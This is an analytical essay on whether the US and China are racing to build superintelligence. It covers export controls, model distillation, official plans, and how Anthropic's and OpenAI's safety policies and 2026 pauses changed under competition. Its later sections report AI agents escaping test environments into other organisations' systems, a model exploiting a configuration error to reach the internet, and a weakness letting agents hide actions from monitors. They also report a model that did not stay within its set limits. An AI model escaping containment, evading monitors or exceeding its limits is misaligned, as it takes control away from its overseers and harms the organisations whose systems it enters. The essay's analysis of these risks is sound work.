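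Few H200s seem to have reached China at first. By late February 2026, Nvidia had a licence for only small quantities and had earned nothing from them, partly because Beijing was discouraging companies from buying American chips. This is some evidence that Beijing was not putting superintelligence ahead of all other goals, since a government that thought it was close and decisive would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Beijing may also have worried about security or about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

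On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a summit in Shenzhen, China, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on to China.

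The rule has large exceptions. The Business Times reports that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States and use overseas data centres for content recommendation. The rule also came late, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had promised in early 2025 to replace Biden's licensing system but did nothing until November 2026, while restricted chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over selling chips abroad.

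These reversals suggest that fear of China does not dominate American policy. An administration that consistently feared a Chinese superintelligence would not have allowed H200 sales or left the overseas route open for so long. Nvidia's sales and the trade truce with Beijing evidently influenced policy too.

### Whether the controls buy time for safety

Supporters say the controls let American developers be careful without losing the race. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the testing required by recent safety bills might cost a company $25 million, while training a next-generation model costs $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told its author that delays and staff time would bring the total closer to 1 per cent of training costs. If further rules raised that to 2 per cent, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one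 9.8 times as large. Selling China the best chip that officials were considering in 2025 would have reduced the American advantage far more, to about two to one.

This is a strong argument against the claim that modest safety rules would let China win. It is much weaker when applied to more demanding precautions, such as stopping for six months to study a model. The United States could stop that long and stay ahead if a tenfold advantage in computing power really were worth one or two years, but the stop could use up most or all of its lead in released models.

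An individual company has even less time to spare. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A company that paused might stay ahead of China but still lose its lead to another American company. Export controls can't solve that problem, so the government would have to make all the leading American companies slow down together.

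Critics say the controls push China to become self-sufficient. Shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9 per cent when the November rule came out. Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, told The Business Times that China's priority was to stop depending on the United States within two to three years, and that this timeline had "accelerated". Astral Codex Ten replies that China would develop its own chips whether or not it could buy American ones. Beijing did have plans for this well before 2022, but the controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Supporters are therefore betting that superintelligence will arrive before Chinese chips catch up. If it arrives in the 2040s, the controls may have helped to create a stronger competitor.

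The Cairo Review also argues that the controls have blocked international work on AI safety, because no agreement can succeed without China. Beijing's reaction to the November rule partly supports this. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of abusing export controls and said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* that Beijing is watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment". But officials still planned to discuss AI safety around the summit, so the controls had not ended all cooperation.

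### Copying, theft and open publication

China doesn't have to match American computing power if its companies can learn from American models. One way is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Another is having the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. After Kimi K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to export controls.

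The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 was good at programming but much weaker at cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a company copying its models would get few such answers to train on. But Moonshot may simply not have prioritized hacking, since none of the 35 tests it published for Kimi K3 covered it. Fable's answers could probably have shaped only the last stage of Kimi K3's training, because Fable came out only 37 days earlier, which is very little time to train a model of that size. Earlier Claude models may have contributed more.

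Chinese developers have disputed similar claims. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that web pages in its training data might contain text that OpenAI's models had written. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the training data. Even if the accusations are true, nobody has shown how many months of progress the copying saved.

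Stealing a model's weights would shorten the lead far more, but no public case shows that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. An American jury convicted him in January 2026.

Distillation requires access to the model being copied, so American companies can make it harder by keeping their best models private. But China would then look closer to the United States than it is.

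Publishing a model's weights shares its developer's progress with everyone, including rivals. American companies can study Kimi K3 as easily as Chinese ones can, so China also gives away part of any lead it gains. But publication is permanent, and it increases the number of people who could cause an accident or misuse a model. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Even if the United States and China both slowed down, other developers could keep improving models that were already published.

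### Whether the race is close

The race is fairly close in publicly known models. Chinese companies are probably four to eight months behind in general ability, nearly level in some kinds of programming, and further behind on difficult cyberattacks. The United States is far ahead in computing power and chip production. A leader could reasonably conclude from new products that any delay would let China win, or from chips that there is time for caution.

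Which measure matters more depends on how superintelligence arrives. If progress continues at its current pace, a six-month lead gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival. But if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up tenfold, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, a country six months ahead could make five years' worth of progress before its rival reached the same starting point. The number of these AI systems it could run would depend on its chips, so the American advantage in computing power would matter much more than it does today.

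## What Washington and Beijing say they are trying to build

A country can be a few months behind in AI without trying to build superintelligence. Each country's fear that the other will win is well founded only if the other wants to build it first. Government plans and speeches are the obvious place to look for that aim, and they also show whether officials name the other country as an opponent or mention the danger of losing control.

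### American plans to win

The plainest official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body with no power to start one. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) is to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Most writers would call such a system superintelligence, or something close to it.

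The recommendation doesn't require developers to show that they can control the AGI before they build or use it. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence behind it "threadbare". The recommendation shows that some influential Americans wanted a race, but it is weak evidence that China was already in one.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", describes a race to build the largest AI "ecosystem" rather than superintelligence. Its opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, compare AI to the space race and predict that the winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the expectation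 that AGI was close harmful and "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

An official who thinks of winning in this way can count the sale of advanced chips to China as a success, while one who expects the first superintelligence to decide everything would see the same sale as help for the enemy. The administration's reversals on export controls make more sense if it employs both kinds of official.

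Beijing can't easily tell which kind will prevail. In his foreword to the plan, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He may have been thinking of market share, but a Chinese official could reasonably read the phrase as a bid for a decisive strategic advantage. The foreword mentions only "global competitors", though other parts of the plan are openly about China, including one on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

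The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. But it presents the problem mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. None of its measures requires officials to consider whether a superintelligence might escape.

Trump's statements in 2026 were more openly about beating China. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. That September he dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying all the country needed was a smart president. In Shenzhen two months later he said the technology had "some bad elements" that required care, but he didn't say what they were (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

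In a 2026 post quoted by Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the real threat to AI safety as "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". If a government understands safety as staying ahead, it sees no tradeoff between safety and speed. Nothing in the post suggests that Bessent had weighed the risk of losing control of AI and decided to accept it.

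The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance. He doesn't believe that AI is likely to escape control, so he isn't choosing a probable catastrophe over defeat, even though his position sounds like "Better dead than Red". People who talk this way may still support the same reckless policies as someone who would make that choice. Evidence that the danger is real might change their minds, but an argument that extinction is worse than defeat would have little effect.

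### What Biden's officials said in private

Better evidence that fear of China affected decisions comes from the previous administration. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's top officials came back to China. The officials also discussed ethics, misinformation and job losses, but according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they were much franker in private, and said that they had weighed every move and "every risk" with the aim of staying ahead of China.

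Transformer traces this outlook to three beliefs that spread among Washington's policy experts after ChatGPT appeared: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. If senior officials held all three, that would establish the first link in the claim and much of the second.

It is less clear that they gave up caution. The phrase "every risk" comes from the reporters' summary and could include diplomatic risks, such as angering allies with export controls. The same administration set up an AI safety institute and required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. It seems to have responded to its fear mostly by trying to slow China down.

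The Axios account also shows that a government can think about a rival more than its public statements suggest. If that was true of Washington, it may also be true of Beijing, where reporters have far less access to officials.

### Chinese plans

American worries about losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The United States therefore did not invent the rivalry, although neither the plan nor the speech made superintelligence the goal.

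The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is the most detailed account of what Beijing now wants from AI. Beijing asks officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence and resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015. It lists ordinary risks, including opaque models, false answers and discrimination.

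Chinese planners also compare AI to different technologies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in a *People's Daily* article. Countries benefit from electricity by using it widely, and generating it first doesn't give a country control of the world. If the two governments think of AI this differently, both could be trying to lead in it while pursuing different goals.

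AGI appears in some official Chinese texts. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing it and to guard against the risks. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase is cautious, but the previous plan, from 2021, listed narrower research goals such as specialised chips and language processing. AGI has moved up the agenda, though the success of ChatGPT would explain this just as well as a decision to race.

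The Chinese term is about as ambiguous as "Super Intelligence" in American statements. It translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can refer to a versatile system useful in many industries.

### What Chinese officials mean by "controllable"

Chinese leaders mention control more often than American ones. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced that July, asks countries to ensure the "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" of AI, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report in The Wire China.

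The word "controllable" can mislead foreign readers. In Chinese technology policy, it often means that a product doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and a controllable chatbot may be one that avoids forbidden political topics. Counting how often officials use the word would therefore overstate their concern about AI escaping human control.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, explicitly lists the possibility that future AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. This is good evidence that some of the government's expert advisers take loss of control seriously. But a technical committee doesn't set national priorities, and the document doesn't show that Xi would give up economic growth or a military advantage to avoid the danger.

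Chinese documents about AI rarely name the United States as an opponent, though it is sometimes the obvious target. In a July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He was speaking to foreign governments that Beijing hopes to win over, so the speech is better evidence of Chinese diplomacy than of what Chinese laboratories are doing.

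### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies openly want what Chinese plans leave out. DeepSeek has said since its founding in 2023 that its aim is AGI. At Alibaba's cloud computing conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty and only a beginning. The final goal, he said, was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. He described three stages:

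- AI learns from human knowledge and becomes able to reason;
- it uses tools and acts in the world to help people, which he considered the current stage;
- it learns directly from the physical world and improves itself.

The last stage resembles the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most dangerous step. The speech alone shows that someone in China is aiming for superintelligence.

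The government does not necessarily have the same aim. Companies use such goals to recruit researchers and attract investors. Alibaba's shares rose sharply on the day Wu spoke, when he also promised to spend more on AI. The company had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. American companies spend far more. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) had raised, including from its stock market listing, with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

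Low spending doesn't prove low ambition either, because a company that can't buy chips may have no choice but to concentrate on efficiency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. On national strategy, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly thinks that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital but plenty of industrial data. If the chip shortage ended, the laboratories' plans might change.

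Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, who signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, think a true AGI would need a body or some other way to interact with the physical world. A government that listens to them might invest heavily in robots and see little urgency in building the largest possible language model, and it could be surprised if they are wrong.

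### Who tells the story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the fullest case that the race to superintelligence is largely American, by comparing what Americans say about China with Chinese policy and public debate. In The Wire China, he and Loke add that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They conclude that the AGI race is real, but that it is between American companies.

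*When the Chips Are Down*, which he wrote with three colleagues in April 2026, examines who has spread the story and what they gained. Transformer's article, by one of the co-authors, draws on the same research. It follows the story through advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying papers and government appointments:

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted or received |
|---|---|---|
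| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | More military spending on AI; a $249 million defence contract in 2022 |
| Opponents of a Californian safety bill, 2024 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
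| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 30 mentions in its proposals for the Action Plan | Faster data centre construction, looser copyright rules and government customers |

In 2017, according to a New Yorker report, Sam Altman asked for billions in public money for OpenAI and told US intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the congressional commission recommended that the United States start an AGI Manhattan Project. Nobody has shown that Altman's claim influenced the commissioners. One of them, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

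This method is good at showing motives but much worse at showing whether a claim is true, since an arms manufacturer can have a motive to warn about an enemy and still be right. To establish that China isn't racing, researchers need evidence from China. For that, the argument relies on public plans, the views of advisers and the absence of a visible government project. American companies also lobby openly, while much of the Chinese debate takes place in private, so a search of public texts would find more race talk in the United States even if officials in both countries talked about racing equally often.

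Not everyone who spread the story wanted fewer rules. Transformer lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, RAND and the foundation Open Philanthropy among those who influenced Biden's policy, and they supported export controls partly because they were concerned about catastrophic risks. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he wanted democracies to get ahead and restrict their rivals' access to chips. His change of position is a small example of what the claim predicts, since he joined a competition he had warned about.

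*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of academic and policy writing, gives government officials a larger role in creating the idea of an AI cold war. It finds that the idea comes largely from "securitisation", in which officials and commentators treat a technology as a matter of national survival because it has military uses. That would happen to some degree without corporate lobbying.

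### Whether China is racing quietly

A government that thought superintelligence would be decisive might keep its project secret. The United States didn't announce the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to end it. The lack of any mention of a superintelligence project in Chinese documents is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing doesn't have one.

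Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has secretly made superintelligence its top priority. Beijing's public documents would show no sign of that priority perhaps 80 per cent of the time if it existed, and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding no sign of it then lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 27 per cent.

Evidence about chips can be much stronger. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a racing government would have visibly centralised its computing power by now, and a 5 per cent chance that any other government would have. Finding no such effort would then lower the same estimate from 30 per cent to about 12. These numbers are only illustrative. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

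This evidence has gaps too. Chinese companies use some computing power abroad, and Beijing could rely on several competing companies, as Washington does, instead of a single project. In 2024 Beijing set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Better chips would help with any later push for superintelligence, although China would want them anyway to escape American export controls.

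Beijing's orders to officials are harder to dismiss than its speeches. AI Plus sets priorities for ministries and provinces, which compete to meet its targets. If the plan were a cover for pursuing AGI, Beijing would be diverting thousands of officials from its real priority. It seems more plausible that the leadership means what it says about using AI in factories and hospitals, and also supports a few laboratories trying to build AGI. The two policies are compatible, and supporting the laboratories would cost little.

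Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees growing agreement in both capitals that success in AI could be the dominant factor in their rivalry. But she told Gulf News that Americans are racing towards AGI while China concentrates on applying existing AI (*What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*). A Lowy Institute commentary describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and says they could probably follow closely if an American laboratory reached superintelligence.

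Following closely may be a sensible policy for a government that doubts AGI is near. It costs less than leading, and China can speed up later. It becomes a bad policy only if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage within weeks. Beijing may therefore be holding back because it doubts AGI is near. If so, it would start racing once it no longer had those doubts.

On balance, the public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the Chinese government has not been racing to superintelligence. It does not support the same conclusion about Chinese companies, and it gives little assurance about what Beijing would do if it came to believe AGI was imminent.

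### How belief in a race can start one

Each government has to guess what the other will do, partly from what it says. In the trust game from the LessWrong post, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. Suppose Beijing puts that likelihood at 60 per cent, then reads an American plan for unchallenged dominance and lowers its estimate to 30 per cent. It should now race, even though its goals have not changed and the American government may only have meant to sell more chips. Washington would then see China racing and conclude that it had been right.

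Public rhetoric can also weaken the people in each country who argue for caution. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said its opening line made life very hard for people in China calling for safety guardrails. In Washington, when Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international AI rules alongside two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

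Such language has so far had little visible effect on Chinese policy. AI Plus, which appeared a month after the Action Plan, still concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, and the five-year plan eight months later promised only to explore paths to AGI. Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review essay, thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew the American argument about decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its consequences. That may have changed since, as American models have become more powerful.

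Softer language from Washington would probably not be enough to reverse the process, because export controls and enormous data centres give Beijing stronger reasons to expect a race than slogans do. American analysts who distrust Xi's speeches also have little reason to expect Chinese analysts to trust Trump's.

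## How AI companies and governments have acted under competition

The actions of companies and governments are better evidence than officials' statements of whether a race has made anyone less careful. Since 2025, two leading American developers have made some of their safety promises depend on how their competitors behave. Both have also paused some of their most advanced work for days or weeks because they thought it was too dangerous to continue.

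### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage that committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this pledge. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its plans are now public goals instead of firm commitments.

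Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic also said that politicians now put competitiveness and growth first, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

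Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes a "collective action problem" among AI developers. If one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

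The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. An intelligence recursion would begin at roughly that point.

- If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
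- If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as long as it needs to match them.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to do so.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic employee points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post replies that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger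 thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the honesty but says that Anthropic now relies on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks.

Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition can make a developer withdraw a safety promise. It is weaker evidence that competition makes developers less cautious in practice, because Anthropic made the change before its models reached the levels where the old policy would have required the hardest safeguards. It also doesn't show that China was the cause, since Anthropic's explanation never mentions China and the commitments refer only to "competitors", the closest of which are American.

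### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI made a smaller change in April 2025, when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as hacking, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. The 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out.

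The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, they gain little from a less protected OpenAI model. But each developer's system can escape independently of the others. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance with full safeguards and 2 per cent with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards raises the chance that at least one system escapes from 10.9 to 11.8 per cent, an increase of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the rival didn't exist.

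The clause is less dangerous than the behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other. OpenAI promises to stay slightly more careful than its competitor, so two companies with the same clause couldn't lead each other to drop all their safeguards. But the least careful developer could still lower the standard for everyone.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It may have had an opportunity in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that failed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, but OpenAI tightened its own rules the following month. This is a weak test of whether OpenAI would use the clause, because Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", which could be Google as easily as Moonshot. The clause may not last,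 since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

### Governments that cite China against regulation

Politicians name China much more openly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. President Trump had already dismissed AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership.

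Abiri argues that the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead won through speed will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall. He disputes the first because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That is a good reason not to rely on a lead in models, but it is weak evidence about the American lead in chips, which has been more durable. He disputes the second by citing research that generally found environmental rules had small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, because developers lose time when they have to wait for test results, and in a fast race a few months could matter more than the cost of compliance.

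Some people who cite competition with China when opposing AI regulation may have other reasons for opposing it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that some of the most vocal also support selling advanced chips to China. His main example is David Sacks, who opposed AI safety rules and questioned the Biden administration's controls on chip sales. Both positions fit Sacks's view that winning the race means selling American technology to the world, but they would be inconsistent for someone whose main fear was a Chinese superintelligence.

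The argument about China doesn't always prevent regulation. The proposed ban on state regulation never became law, and California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety policies. Anthropic supports such requirements. But these laws require much less than a pause, and nobody knows how many stricter bills legislators decided not to propose because of China.

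### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI has published more details:

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Some work met the new rules by 18 August, but much was still on hold |
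| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The pause ended |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run went ahead |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed |
| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in Artificial Analysis' rankings by November |

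OpenAI's written rules seem to have had some effect. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. His position is close to the opposite of Anthropic's argument that a careful developer may achieve little by pausing alone.

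The two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days, about a tenth of the lead over China if CAISI's estimate of eight months is right, or a fifth if the lead is four months. They were riskier in the competition with other American companies, where leads have usually been shorter. The true delay could be more or less than 25 days, because smaller training runs continued during the August pause while other work waited longer for secure environments.

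OpenAI was also slow to take some precautions. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the rules before any model reached Critical capability. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite only after warning that Astra might already have reached that level. Constantin adds that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and so had not been monitoring it. Haste may have contributed to that mistake, but so might overconfidence.

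On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the company's highest risk category. This led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

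OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company with no competitors might have waited for that verification, though no public evidence shows that competition shortened the pause.

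OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new requirements slow down releases. But it also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic at first saw no need to slow down, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), published on 19 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause. A company can therefore still pause after dropping such a pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that promise.

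### Calls for everyone to slow down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

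Outside evaluation barely slows a company down, so a company can accept it without waiting for its rivals. A company that deliberately slows its development loses more ground, and both companies want others to slow down too. The same month, OpenAI called for international standards to help solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

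One would expect companies in a trust game to make these statements. But leading companies could also benefit from rules that made it harder for smaller ones to catch up. Critics have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of slowing AI progress, and Business Today asked in a headline whether their aim was safety or market control. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than such statements that it takes the danger seriously, because it gave something up by pausing whether or not anyone else joined.

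On 29 September President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company could worry a little less that its American competitors are cutting corners, but the accord gives them no reason to worry less about Chinese developers.

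### Safety practice in China

Since August 2023, binding rules in China have required companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before releasing generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for companies to test a model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, business practices or people's rights.

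These rules show that Beijing is willing to delay product launches to control what chatbots say. They offer much less protection against losing control of AI, because they do not apply to models that developers use only for their own research. The American incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing, before any release. Beijing has also been slow to pass a broader AI law. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025, which may reflect a greater emphasis on growth.

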